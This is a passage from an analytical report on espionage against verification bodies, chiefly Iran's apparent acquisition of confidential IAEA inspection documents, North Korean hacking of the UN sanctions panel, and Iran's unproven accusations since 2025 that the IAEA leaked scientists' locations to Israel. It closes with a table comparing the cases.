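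Evidence that information passed from the IAEA to Mossad would have to come from a document or a witness. If a mistake found only in an IAEA record, such as a misspelt name or a wrong job title, reappeared in a Mossad file, it would suggest that the information came from the agency, just as the barcode on Marsalek's papers pointed to Austria. Testimony from an inspector or a retired Israeli officer would also carry weight if it included details that others could confirm.

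Iran could unilaterally release its records of Ahmadi Roshan's meetings with inspectors, giving the dates, places and inspectors' names but leaving out the other Iranians present. The IAEA would then have to explain why it said it did not know him.

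## How Iran obtained the IAEA's confidential documents

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA told its board that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Three years earlier, journalists had seen papers from Tehran that appeared to show that Iranian officials had the inspectors' questions while preparing for an inspection. There is good evidence that Iran had IAEA documents, but nobody has publicly explained how it got them.

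### One sentence in the May 2025 report

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) responds to the board's November 2024 request for a full account of Iran's cooperation with the agency. Much of it concerns four places where the agency believed Iran had done undeclared nuclear work, mainly in the early 2000s. Murphy, who saw the confidential English text for Reuters, reported that the agency claimed "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential agency documents. The agency said this raised serious concerns about the country's "spirit of collaboration" and could undermine safeguards in Iran.

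The whole finding is that sentence, paragraph 60 of the report. The IAEA put it at the end of a list of lesser examples of poor cooperation, after complaints about Iran's explanations of a bunker and some security cameras. The agency did not say how many documents Iran had, what they were, when Iran got them or how it found out. The sentence has no footnote, although the report has more than 70. "Collected" could mean that Iranian agents stole the papers, bought them or received them from a friendly government.

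The agency was much more specific elsewhere in the report, giving the dates of two explosive tests in 2003 and the number of containers, 13, that Iran had used to clear out one site. It therefore probably kept paragraph 60 brief on purpose. Naming the papers would have shown Iran which of its acquisitions the agency knew about, and describing the evidence might have exposed whoever supplied it.

A week later, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, wrote that the documents included questions the agency planned to ask at upcoming inspections. Paragraph 60 does not mention questions. The three may have had a source who knew more, or may have assumed the finding referred to the papers described in the press in 2022.

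The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said at a press conference on 9 June that the matter "dates to a few years ago" and that the agency had determined "with all clarity" that its documents were in Iranian hands. A reporter asked what the documents were, and whether they were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency. "No," Grossi replied, according to Murphy. He added that the agency had received documents from member states and made its own assessments of documents and equipment.

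Grossi's answer is ambiguous. He may have been describing what Iran obtained, which would mean that Iran had seen other governments' intelligence as well as the agency's own analysis, or he may only have been describing the kinds of material the agency works with. By saying "no", he ruled out that the documents were originally Iranian, but not that the agency learned of their loss from Israel.

The date of the loss is also unclear. Grossi said "a few years ago," but the papers in the press reports date from 2004 to 2006. He may have meant when the agency discovered the loss, since Israel took the Iranian archive containing those papers in 2018 and their existence became public in 2022. Otherwise there was a second, more recent loss that the agency has not described. That would be more worrying, because the person or weakness responsible might still be at the agency.

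The finding had little formal effect. On 12 June the IAEA board declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The resolution made the report public but does not mention the documents.

### The papers from Tehran

The earlier evidence comes from the Iranian nuclear archive that Mossad stole. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) describes confidential IAEA reports from the archive that Iranian officials had annotated. Intelligence officials told the Wall Street Journal that the reports circulated among senior people in Iran's military, government and nuclear programme between 2004 and 2006. According to several of the accompanying Iranian records, the reports were obtained through "intelligence methods".

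The clearest example concerns a heavy-water site near Arak, south-west of Tehran. Heavy water is used in a type of reactor that produces plutonium as a by-product. Iran's intelligence service warned officials, including Ali Shamkhani, then the defence minister, three days before an IAEA inspection there, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers*. An IAEA document sent to them on 19 May 2004 set out what the agency knew about the site and 18 questions it intended to ask. The Associated Press' *Israel says Iran spied on nuclear inspectors 2 decades ago* (2022) describes a 2004 Iranian memo that accompanied 27 pages of classified IAEA documents for the Arak inspection, which were probably the same material.

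Iran voluntarily applied the additional protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, which gave inspectors unusually wide access. During that period, some Iranian officials were reading the inspectors' confidential documents.

Another memo, from 2006, offered a translation of a "highly confidential agency report" on the Green Salt Project, which the United States described as an Iranian plan linking uranium work, explosives testing and a missile warhead. A third set of documents concerns the Gachin uranium mine. In handwritten notes, an Iranian official asked for the liquidation date of the company that had run the mine to be changed from 2001 to 2003 because the IAEA would be asking about it, and added, "We must hurry."

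The Journal's intelligence sources said the later date let Iran attribute the mine's early work to a private company serving the civilian programme, when the defence ministry had been in charge. The IAEA's 2025 report makes this motive more plausible, because the agency assessed that ore from the mine had supplied an undeclared plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003. This shows what Iran would have wanted to hide, though it does not prove that anyone altered the company's records.

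On 31 May 2022 Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, released some of the files. He quoted a note in which Iran's defence minister at the time warned Fakhrizadeh that the agency would ask questions "sooner or later" and that they would need "a comprehensive cover story" (Israeli Prime Minister's Office, *PM Bennett on Iranian FM's remarks in Davos*, 2022).

Israel had a political reason to publish the stolen documents. It was trying to dissuade the United States and other powers from reviving the 2015 nuclear deal, as Reuters noted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel's Bennett Releases Documents Iran Stole from UN Watchdog* (2022). The Wall Street Journal had obtained its documents from an intelligence agency in a country opposed to Iran's nuclear programme. The public has therefore seen only what Iran's opponents chose to show. The Media Line's *Bennett Releases Nuclear Documents Stolen From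 Iran* reported that Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, had already dismissed the spying charge as "lies, lots of lies".

A former IAEA official told the Journal that the agency papers were authentic, but the Associated Press could not immediately authenticate the Persian ones. A genuine IAEA paper in Israel's possession shows only that someone had obtained it. The link to Iran depends on the Persian memos and notes, which a forger could in theory have added.

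Forgery is unlikely, however. American and British officials judged the archive genuine. The IAEA has the whole archive, according to Albright and colleagues, so it could compare the copies with its own files before claiming conclusive evidence. The agency itself has now said, despite the embarrassment, that Iran had IAEA documents, whether or not paragraph 60 refers to these particular papers.

The confidential documents passed from the IAEA to Iran, from Iran to Israel, and then to journalists. Israel, itself an IAEA member, therefore obtained them without having to spy on the agency.

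### What a state gains from the questions

Inspectors often have information that the inspected state does not know they have, such as a satellite picture or a procurement record from a member state. They may ask a general question to see whether the answer matches that information. If the answer is false, they learn that something is wrong and that they should trust the state's other answers less.

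David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the Journal that seeing the questions defeats this method because Iran could admit what the agency already knew, volunteer what it was likely to discover anyway, and concentrate on hiding the rest.

An inspection depends heavily on the state not knowing what information the agency has. Suppose a state has to tell ten lies, and the agency has contrary information on one subject in five. If the state does not know which subjects those are, and the overlaps are independent, the probability that all ten lies survive is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. A state that has read the agency's file can lie only about the other subjects, and all ten lies will survive the first round of questions. These numbers are invented, and a real agency would keep investigating.

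The agency may end up worse off than if it had not asked. A state that admits awkward facts and never contradicts the evidence appears honest, so the agency may close a question it should have pursued.

Leaked questions can also endanger the people who supplied the information behind them. If a question includes a detail that only a few employees knew, the state's security service has a short list of suspects. Nobody has reported that Iran identified an informant from the Arak papers, but a list of what the agency knew about the site would have helped it look for one.

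The warning three days before the inspection was probably less valuable to Iran than learning which sites the IAEA suspected before the agency raised them would have been, because the IAEA gives notice of many visits. Norman and Rasmussen reported that Iranian officials discussed cleaning sites before inspectors arrived, and the IAEA's 2025 report lists demolition or clearing at all four places it investigated.

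The dates do not show that stolen IAEA documents prompted Iran to clear these sites. Iran demolished the buildings at Lavisan-Shian between December 2003 and March 2004, months after the site had been publicly identified. It demolished most of Varamin in early 2004, while closing the plant and 15 years before the agency asked about it. Clearing at Turquzabad began in July 2018, after the theft of the archive had given Iran reason to fear what Israel knew. The timing at Marivan looks suspicious, because demolition began in July 2019, a month before the agency sent its questions about the site. But the agency had just told Iran what its samples from Turquzabad contained, which alone could have alarmed Tehran. The IAEA did not connect any of this work to the documents.

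### Iran's reply

Iran answered on 3 June 2025 in a note that the IAEA circulated to all members as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran objected to the "slanderous language in paragraph 60" and said the agency had presented no "substantiated proof or document". It demanded that the agency withdraw the accusation and said the matter would stay on Iran's agenda until then.

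Iran is right that the IAEA has shown no proof. A government cannot easily rebut a charge that doesn't identify a document or a date, and the agency expects much more detail from Iran when it asks about a particle of uranium. Outsiders have to trust the agency's judgement that its evidence is conclusive.

But Iran does not expressly say in its reply that it never had the documents. It calls the charge slander, which implies that the charge is false, and then focuses on the lack of evidence. Elsewhere in the note, Iran gives detailed explanations for a demolished building, a salt-extraction business and the installation of security cameras. The lack of similar detail about the documents is only weak evidence against Iran, because it may have had nothing to add about documents it never held.

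Iran also complained that the agency relied on fabricated Israeli information about the four sites. If the evidence behind paragraph 60 came from the archive, Iran could make the same objection to it. But the agency could authenticate copies of its own papers much more easily than an Iranian memo or a photograph of an Iranian test site.

### How the papers might have left the agency

The phrase "intelligence methods" is too broad to show how Iran obtained the documents. Albright called the loss "a serious breach of IAEA internal security", which suggests an insider or an intrusion at headquarters. That is plausible for the Arak papers, since a list of questions for an inspection would normally stay with the secretariat and not go to the board.

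The inspectors would also have needed the questions with them in Iran, where Iranian agents could have copied a laptop or photographed papers in a hotel room. However, the reported three days' warning suggests that Iran had at least some of the material before the visit. An analyst, a contractor or a government that had helped prepare the inspection could also have passed the material on.

Iran may have obtained the report on the Green Salt Project in a different way. If it was a paper for the board, any of the 35 delegations could have supplied it, and Iran would not have needed access to the secretariat's files. Nobody has published enough about either document to show which explanation is right, and no suspect has been publicly named. The agency has not said whether it found the source or fixed the security weakness.

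### North Korea and the UN sanctions panel

The methods used against another group of monitors, the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on North Korea, are much better known. The panel gathered information from governments and others about breaches of the sanctions on the country's weapons programmes. It did not inspect North Korean sites, but North Korea could have learned from the panel's files which of its violations had been noticed.

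On 8 May 2017 hackers breached the computer of an expert on the UN panel monitoring sanctions against North Korea by sending a compressed file with a highly personalised message, according to NDTV's *UN's North Korea Sanctions Monitors Hit by Sustained Cyber Attack*. The panel's chair warned UN officials that the message showed "very detailed insight" into the panel's investigations and working methods. The hackers must have learned a good deal about the panel beforehand, perhaps from similar attacks on members of the Security Council's sanctions committee in 2016. Nobody had identified the hackers at the time.

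The panel described more spearphishing in its later reports and attributed much of it to Kimsuky, a hacking group that the panel placed under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency. Security Affairs' *North Korea APT group targeted tens of UN Security Council officials* recounts that one expert received a fake security alert that appeared to come from the UN, and that a separate campaign targeted 38 email addresses linked to Security Council members. In 2020 the panel reported attacks on at least 11 officials from six council members. The hackers used WhatsApp as well as email and pursued some people "throughout the lifetime of their career", according to NK News. A panel expert received another malicious email that October.

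Kimsuky also targeted the IAEA. According to Cho's *UN "North Korean hacker group 'Kimsuky' hacks IAEA and KAI"*, the panel described phishing attacks in which the group lured targets to fake websites to collect their personal information. It is unclear from the published account whether anyone at the agency fell for the attacks.

In its last report, in March 2024, the panel said that Kimsuky was probably responsible for persistent attempts to compromise one member's private email account the year before. Private accounts are obvious targets because UN security staff do not run them and their owners may still use them to discuss work or arrange travel. Attackers also pursue officials throughout their careers, and a former monitor may remember a great deal after losing the protection of an official account.

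The attribution is less certain than the one in The Hague. The panel was investigating attacks on itself, some of its information came from a government that the public summaries do not name, and it used the words "probably" and "likely". But the attacks continued for years against people who had little in common except their work on North Korea, and few other states would have had as strong a motive.

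The IAEA described Iran's conduct as contrary to the spirit of cooperation. The panel took a firmer position on attacks against itself and the sanctions committee, saying that they "amount to sanctions evasion", according to The Record.

The panel kept publishing its findings despite the hacking. It issued 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April.

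## Iran's accusations since the war of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 an Iranian website published documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel. Iranian media claimed the documents showed Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, cooperating with Israel's envoy to the agency. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials have since made four accusations, often mixing them together: that Grossi works with Israel, that IAEA staff told Israel where Iran's scientists lived, that only the agency could have revealed the location of a bombed plant, and that its confidential reports leak to the press. The reports certainly leak. Iran has not proved the other three accusations, and the one about the plant is probably false.

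### From the vote in Vienna to the inspectors' departure

Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* reported that the documents appeared overnight on the website IranView24 while the IAEA's board was considering whether Iran had broken its obligations. The board found Iran in non-compliance later that day. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never visited, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

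Israel began bombing early on 13 June, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran counts 1,062 dead on its side in the 12-day war, including 786 military personnel, according to Iran International's *Tehran faults UN nuclear watchdog over response to Israeli, US attacks* (2025). Counts of the nuclear scientists among them vary. Iran's Tasnim news agency named six killed on the first day, and Israel's military said on the second day that it had killed nine. By the end of the war, Israel's ambassador to France had told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died. The later figures cover more days of bombing, and the two sides may disagree about who counts as a nuclear scientist.

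Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote four letters to Grossi between 13 and 22 June, which the IAEA circulated to its members. He accused Grossi of negligence, of failing to condemn the attacks and of being an "accomplice" to them. He did not allege that the agency had given Israel a name, an address or the location of a site. He made such a charge only later, although he had every reason to make it during the bombing. The closest he came in the letters was to object that Israel had misused Grossi's public remark that "very, very destructive force is needed to affect it". He did not say which facility Grossi had been describing.

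The day after the ceasefire, parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, by 221 votes to none with one abstention. The law took effect on 2 July, according to the EU (2025), and on 4 July Grossi said his inspectors had left for Vienna. The law made their return depend on conditions that included the safety of Iran's nuclear facilities and scientists. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said only the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, could readmit them. He added that Iran could not cut cooperation completely, because it needed inspectors present when it refuelled the Bushehr power reactor (Iran Daily's *FM says Iran ‘cannot completely’ break with IAEA*).

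The two sides still disagree about who ended the inspections. Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* says that Iran expelled the inspectors. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), told the agency's board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the IAEA had suspended verification first, and quoted a sentence from Grossi's own report about withdrawing all inspectors "for safety reasons". Both accounts are partly right, because the war stopped the visits and the law gave Iran a reason to refuse them once the bombing had paused.

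### A second war and no return to the bombed sites

Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement on resuming cooperation on 9 September 2025. In November the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding access, and Araghchi announced that Iran no longer considered itself bound by the September agreement. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* covers Iran's reaction.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Both wars began while Tehran and Washington were negotiating over the nuclear programme (SpaceWar's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*). Iran counts 17 waves of strikes on safeguarded sites over the two years, including one on a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor (Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*).

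In June 2026 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for refusing to let inspectors into the bombed facilities or to report on its uranium. The 2025 finding had concerned undeclared nuclear material from decades earlier. An interim deal between Washington and Tehran briefly offered a way to resolve the dispute. *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reports that on 24 June Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the deal, while an Iranian diplomat insisted that any visit would have to wait for a final deal. According to Najafi, the United States resumed its attacks three weeks after signing the interim deal.

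On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any action, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran still grants occasional access to undamaged sites such as Bushehr, but Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by 13 November inspectors had not returned to any of the facilities bombed in June 2025. Iran told the agency that month that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening new attacks, according to Naharnet. At the end of November Eslami was still rejecting the agency's demands, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*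 (2026).

### The charge that Grossi worked with Israel

Most of the published documents concern Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli ambassador to the IAEA. One is an Israeli request for a meeting with Grossi, addressed to him as chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate nuclear export controls. Grossi became head of the IAEA in late 2019, so the request presumably dates from before he had any authority over inspections in Iran. Another is an exchange between Zafary-Odiz and someone called "Ali" about speaking on a university panel. IranView24 said that Ali worked for the IAEA, but Israel Hayom found nothing to support that and described Ali as a representative of the University of Washington.

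The Jerusalem Post reviewed the same release and found public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, correspondence arranging routine consultations, and private emails in which the ambassador promoted Israel's positions. It concluded that nothing showed Grossi departing from neutrality. An Israeli newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but the documents it describes do not support a more damaging one. A director general has to meet ambassadors, and Grossi also travelled to Tehran.

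Iran could reasonably argue that Israeli intelligence set the agency's agenda and that the result suited Israel, which is a better argument than the one in the documents. Israel stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and gave the agency material from it. Yukiya Amano, Grossi's predecessor, did little with that material for months, and the agency did not visit some of the suspected sites until almost the middle of 2019. Grossi pressed harder. His May 2025 report supported the non-compliance finding, and Israel attacked a day after the board adopted the finding.

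But in that account Israel gave information to the IAEA, whereas Iran accuses the IAEA of passing information to Israel. The agency also took its own samples at Turquzabad, one of the four disputed sites, so the case did not rest on Israeli information alone. Araghchi has also accused Grossi of suppressing the agency's 2015 acknowledgement that questions about Iran's past work had been settled. The board did close that file in December 2015, but the agency found the uranium at the undeclared sites later, so the board could not have considered it.

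Iran's intelligence ministry later published a second batch of alleged Israeli files, which it said Israelis had leaked for money. According to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files*, the batch included details of 189 nuclear experts and personal photographs of Grossi. If Israel did hold private photographs of him, it may have been spying on him, which it would have less need to do if he were already helping it. Iran was also publicly claiming to hold a list of another country's nuclear experts, the kind of list it accuses the IAEA of giving to Israel.

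Grossi's main public comment on the trove was that it probably concerned Soreq, an Israeli nuclear research centre under IAEA safeguards. If so, some of the files are genuine, but that doesn't show whether he helped Israel. Iran also accuses him of staying silent about the attacks. On 13 June 2025 he said that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility under any circumstances, but he did not condemn Israel or the United States then or later. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi wrote in June 2026 that this showed Grossi to be "entirely at the disposal of the United States and the West", as Dawn reported. Even if Grossi should have condemned the attacks, his silence afterwards is poor evidence that he supplied information for them.

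On 5 November 2026 Eslami went further and told RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that Grossi had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was passing information to them. He also said that such conduct exposed structural weaknesses in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Anadolu's *İran*. The agency did not immediately respond, Prensa Latina reported. Eslami gave no example of the information, so the agency would have had little to rebut. France, Germany, Britain and the United States had praised the agency's "professional, independent, and impartial work" that September (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)), but the United States had bombed the sites in question, so its endorsement was unlikely to persuade Tehran.

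The public evidence shows that Grossi had contact with Israeli diplomats and that his agency used Israeli intelligence, but not that he gave Israel anything confidential about Iran.

### The scientists' addresses

The most serious of the four accusations is that IAEA staff helped Israel find the people it killed in June 2025. Inspectors had visited Iran's plants for more than 20 years and met many of the people who ran them. Israel killed several scientists at home within hours of starting the war, so it must have had a current list of names and known where each man slept. Because its staff had met some of those men, the IAEA is a natural suspect, particularly in Iran, which had been making the same charge since the killings of 2010 to 2012.

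Iran's claim that the IAEA gave Israel its scientists' addresses is hard to support. A state does not have to give the IAEA even a staff list, and if an inspector passed on a name from memory, Israel would still have had to find the scientist's flat and check that he was living there. Anyone who could do that in Tehran on the night of an attack already had people or surveillance in the city. Israel needed no help to identify Fereydoon Abbasi, who died in the first strikes, because he was on a public sanctions list and had sat in parliament.

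Iran has also provided a competing explanation for the scientists' deaths. In August 2025 it executed Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist, for spying for Israel and helping it to kill a colleague, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Targeted Top Iranian Leaders by Tracing their Bodyguards’ Phones*. If the conviction was sound, an Iranian insider contributed to at least one of the deaths. It may not have been, since Iran has extracted false confessions in such cases before. But if Iran relies on the conviction, it cannot easily say that only the IAEA could have betrayed its scientists.

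No public document shows an IAEA employee passing on a scientist's name or address. Iran says it holds a large collection of secret Israeli files, and it has published material from them to discredit Grossi. A message from the IAEA containing an Iranian scientist's details would have been the most damaging thing it could release. The absence of such a message is only moderate evidence against the accusation, because the files may have come from a research centre or a diplomat's mailbox, which would not contain Mossad's target lists.

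The agency does not appear to have answered this charge in detail. Searching its files for the victims' names would be as useful here as in the earlier cases.

### The plant that made fuel for the Tehran reactor

Eslami's accusation in November 2025 is the only version that outsiders can test. He told a conference in Tehran that the first site struck in June was a plant making fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, which produces medical isotopes, and that "information about this location was held only by the IAEA". Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025) quoted the remark as reported by Iranian media.

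The IAEA had been writing publicly about such a plant for 13 years. From 2012 its reports to the board, later posted on its website, named the Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant at Isfahan and described the conversion of enriched uranium into reactor fuel there. In February 2021 the agency announced that Iran had produced 3.6 grams of uranium metal at the same plant, and newspapers around the world reported it. Abbasi had complained in Vienna in 2012 that the IAEA published too much about Iran's facilities in its reports, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agency alone knew about this one.

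Eslami may have been referring only to which building in the Isfahan complex housed the plant. That detail is not in the reports, and the agency would have had it from the design information Iran provided. But the Iranians who built the plant and worked in it also knew. Commercial satellites photograph the complex regularly, and Israel had been studying it for years.

Eslami may also have meant another plant. On the morning of 13 June, the IAEA passed on Iran's report that Natanz had been hit and Isfahan had not, which conflicts with his statement that the fuel plant was struck first. If Iran had moved the work to a new building and told only the IAEA, the old reports would not settle the matter. Eslami would then need to name the site and the date of the declaration. He has not, and until he does, the claim is best treated as false.

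He also argued that inspectors had been due to visit one of the bombed sites on the morning of the attack. This argument is no stronger than Abbasi's suspicion about the inspection at Fordow in 2012, since inspectors visited so often that the timing could have been a coincidence. It would also be odd for an agency that knew about the attack to send its own staff there.

Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna told the board on 8 September 2026 that breaches of confidentiality "in the past" had helped others to carry out "acts of sabotage" against safeguarded facilities (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). The wording is more careful than Eslami's and identifies no site, date or culprit. "Sabotage" is a strange word for an air raid, so the mission may have been referring to older incidents such as explosions at Natanz. The mission also did not say that the secretariat had secretly passed anything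 to Israel, and a "breach of confidentiality" could be a delegation giving a report to a journalist.

On that reading, Iran has a reasonable point, because detailed reports can help an attacker, as Abbasi had argued. But Israel belongs to the IAEA and receives the reports lawfully, so they can help it without a leak.

The IAEA says that it does not know the exact location of the newest enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. If that plant were bombed, Iran could not credibly accuse the agency of having supplied its coordinates.

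### Reports in the press

Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei complained on 15 November 2026 about early leaks to Western media, and such leaks do happen. The Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS had a story on the report of Friday 13 November before noon that day in Vienna, and Reuters and the Associated Press had also seen the text. In June, Agence France-Presse and the Associated Press also quoted a confidential report within about a day.

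No public evidence supports the rest of his complaint, reported by Sputnik, that the leaks are intentional and result from Western pressure. The journalists do not identify their sources. A Western delegation that wants pressure on Iran has a motive to leak, but other leakers may just be doing a reporter a favour.

Iran also quotes from the confidential reports. In his speech to the board on 9 September 2026, Najafi cited the sentence about withdrawn inspectors from Grossi's report of 1 September, and his mission put the speech online that evening. Quoting one sentence in self-defence is much less serious than giving a reporter the whole text, but a state that thinks a confidential report treats it unfairly also has reasons to quote from it.

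Israel and the United States receive the reports anyway, so the press leaks give them no new military information. The harm to Iran is mainly political, because journalists publish the agency's criticism within hours and Iran's reply arrives after the headlines, in this case two days later. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reported that Baghaei wanted the agency to identify "military aggression" as the main cause of its lost access. Most readers of Friday's stories would have seen only the complaint about Iran.

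### Leaks inside Iran

Israel killed military commanders as well as scientists in June 2025. The IAEA does not inspect army headquarters or record where generals live, so Israel must have had other ways of finding people in Iran, and those methods would also have worked for finding physicists.

Israel apparently found senior Iranian leaders by tracing their bodyguards' phones, according to an Asharq Al-Awsat report that drew on the New York Times. The report described this as one part of a long and often successful campaign that also used spies inside Iran. Mostafa Hashemi Taba, a former Iranian vice president, said after the war that infiltration had "reached the highest echelons of our decision making".

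In a July 2026 interview with the YouTube programme *Majaray-e Jang* (Story of War), Araghchi said that the intelligence breach through which Israel had reached Iran's top leaders "likely still exists", according to Israel National News. The outlet took this to mean that someone deep inside the regime was still talking to Israel, but his words could also describe a compromised telephone network. Iran International's *Araghchi interview draws fire from Iran hardliners* (2026) reported that conservative critics accused him of disclosing sensitive information about wartime security. His admission is more credible than a charge against a foreign body because he had nothing obvious to gain from it.

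Araghchi was not talking about the nuclear scientists. A source inside the Iranian state does not rule out another in Vienna, but it greatly reduces the need for one. By the reasoning applied to the earlier killings, the probability that Israel would have found these men without the IAEA was already high, so their deaths should raise an observer's suspicion of the agency very little.

Blaming the agency is also easier for the officials concerned, because if Israel got all its information from the agency, Iran's security services did not fail. This may explain why the accusation has grown from "negligence" in Eslami's letters to "relaying information" in his interview, although no new evidence became public in between.

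### What the accusation cost

Iran's leak accusations were only one reason for ending the inspections, and probably not the main one. According to Xinhua, the official grounds for the 2025 law were security concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes. The Stimson Center's analysis called that failure "the final straw". But the law's condition about the safety of scientists links it to an old belief in Tehran that inspections get people killed. The hardline newspaper Kayhan claimed that Grossi was an Israeli agent and called for his execution, and France, Germany and Britain condemned the threats against him.

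By September 2026 Najafi was defending Iran's refusal on different grounds. He told the board that granting safe access to bombed facilities was "materially impossible" and cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which let a state suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to fulfil or radically change the circumstances. The argument has some force for visits to damaged buildings during a war, and the IAEA had itself withdrawn inspectors because it feared for their safety. It is much weaker for the updated reports on nuclear material that Iran has also declined to send, which would not require anyone to enter a bombed tunnel. Najafi also said that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its safeguards obligations, although its parliament had voted to suspend cooperation the year before.

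If the IAEA passes on what it learns, as Iran alleges, then a written declaration is as dangerous to Iran as a visit, and Iran has a reason to withhold both even after a peace agreement. The agency cannot easily remove that reason, because it cannot prove that no employee has ever leaked information.

Iran's fear would make sense even if the accusation were false. Iran declared its sites, accepted inspectors for years, and then saw the declared sites bombed twice. Israel may not have needed information from the IAEA to bomb them, but a government in Iran's position would still hesitate to list its surviving equipment for an organisation to which both attackers belong.

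In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Its last estimate, for the day the first war began, was about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where all of that uranium is.

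The loss of inspections has also weakened Iran's position. Najafi reminded the board that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material. That was a strong defence while inspectors were counting the uranium, but it does not cover what has happened to the stock since June 2025. Iran therefore has to ask other governments to take its word when two of them have shown that they are willing to bomb it.

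## How the cases compare and what protection the law gives

Nine proven or alleged cases of spying on verification bodies and similar monitors differ in how the information got out and how much anyone can prove.

| Target | Who acted | Route | What they got | How well proved | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADA and other anti-doping bodies, 2016–2018 | GRU | Spearphishing, hotel Wi-Fi, a partner's login | Athletes' medical records, officials' emails | Officially attributed; American charges untried | Exposure of about 250 athletes; risk to informants |
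| OPCW, April 2018 | GRU | Wi-Fi, from a hotel car park | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Attempt proved; aim uncertain | None known |
| IAEA director general, 2004 | United States | Phone interception | Dozens of conversations | Admitted, but only by anonymous officials | Reason for Iranian diplomats to confide less |
| OPCW's Novichok papers, 2018 | Unknown person in Austria, then Jan Marsalek | A member state's copies | Four papers on the poisoning and the agent | Austrian origin well supported; leaker unknown | Nerve agent formula in private hands |
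| IAEA, about 2004–2006 | Iran | Unknown | Inspection questions and reports | Officially attributed, on unpublished evidence | Chance to prepare answers |
| UN panel on North Korea, 2017–2023 | Probably North Korea | Spearphishing | Access to at least one expert's computer | Officially attributed as probable | Probable insight into investigations |
| IAEA reports on Iran, repeatedly | Unknown recipients | Member states' copies | Confidential reports | Leaks proved; leakers unknown | Bad press before Iran can reply |
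| IAEA, scientists killed 2010–2020 | IAEA inspectors or staff, according to Iran | Insider leak to Israel | Scientists' identities | Alleged | Five deaths, with no public evidence of a link to the agency |
| IAEA, war of June 2025 | Rafael Grossi and his staff, according to Iran | Insider leak to Israel | Scientists' addresses, location of a plant | Alleged; claim about the plant probably false | More deaths, again with no evidence of a link; a further reason for Iran to refuse inspections |

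The most serious alleged harm has the weakest evidence. In The Hague, the GRU left behind a car boot full of equipment and probably learned nothing. Iran claims that leaks led to the deaths of several of its scientists, but it has produced no document or witness to support this. Quiet methods leave the least evidence, so a verification body that guarded only against proven methods would be preparing mostly for operations that fail.

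### Aims, routes and small files

The GRU began publishing athletes' records six days after its last known copying from WADA's database. Iran kept the IAEA papers it had obtained secret, and the public learned of them only in 2022, about 16 years after the date of the latest one. The public therefore probably hears about most thefts meant to damage a body's reputation but few meant to collect its secrets.

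The damage also differs in how long it lasts. Once the IAEA knows that an inspected state has read its questions, it can write new ones, but until then it will trust answers that it should doubt. WADA knew of its loss almost at once but could not make the medical files secret again.

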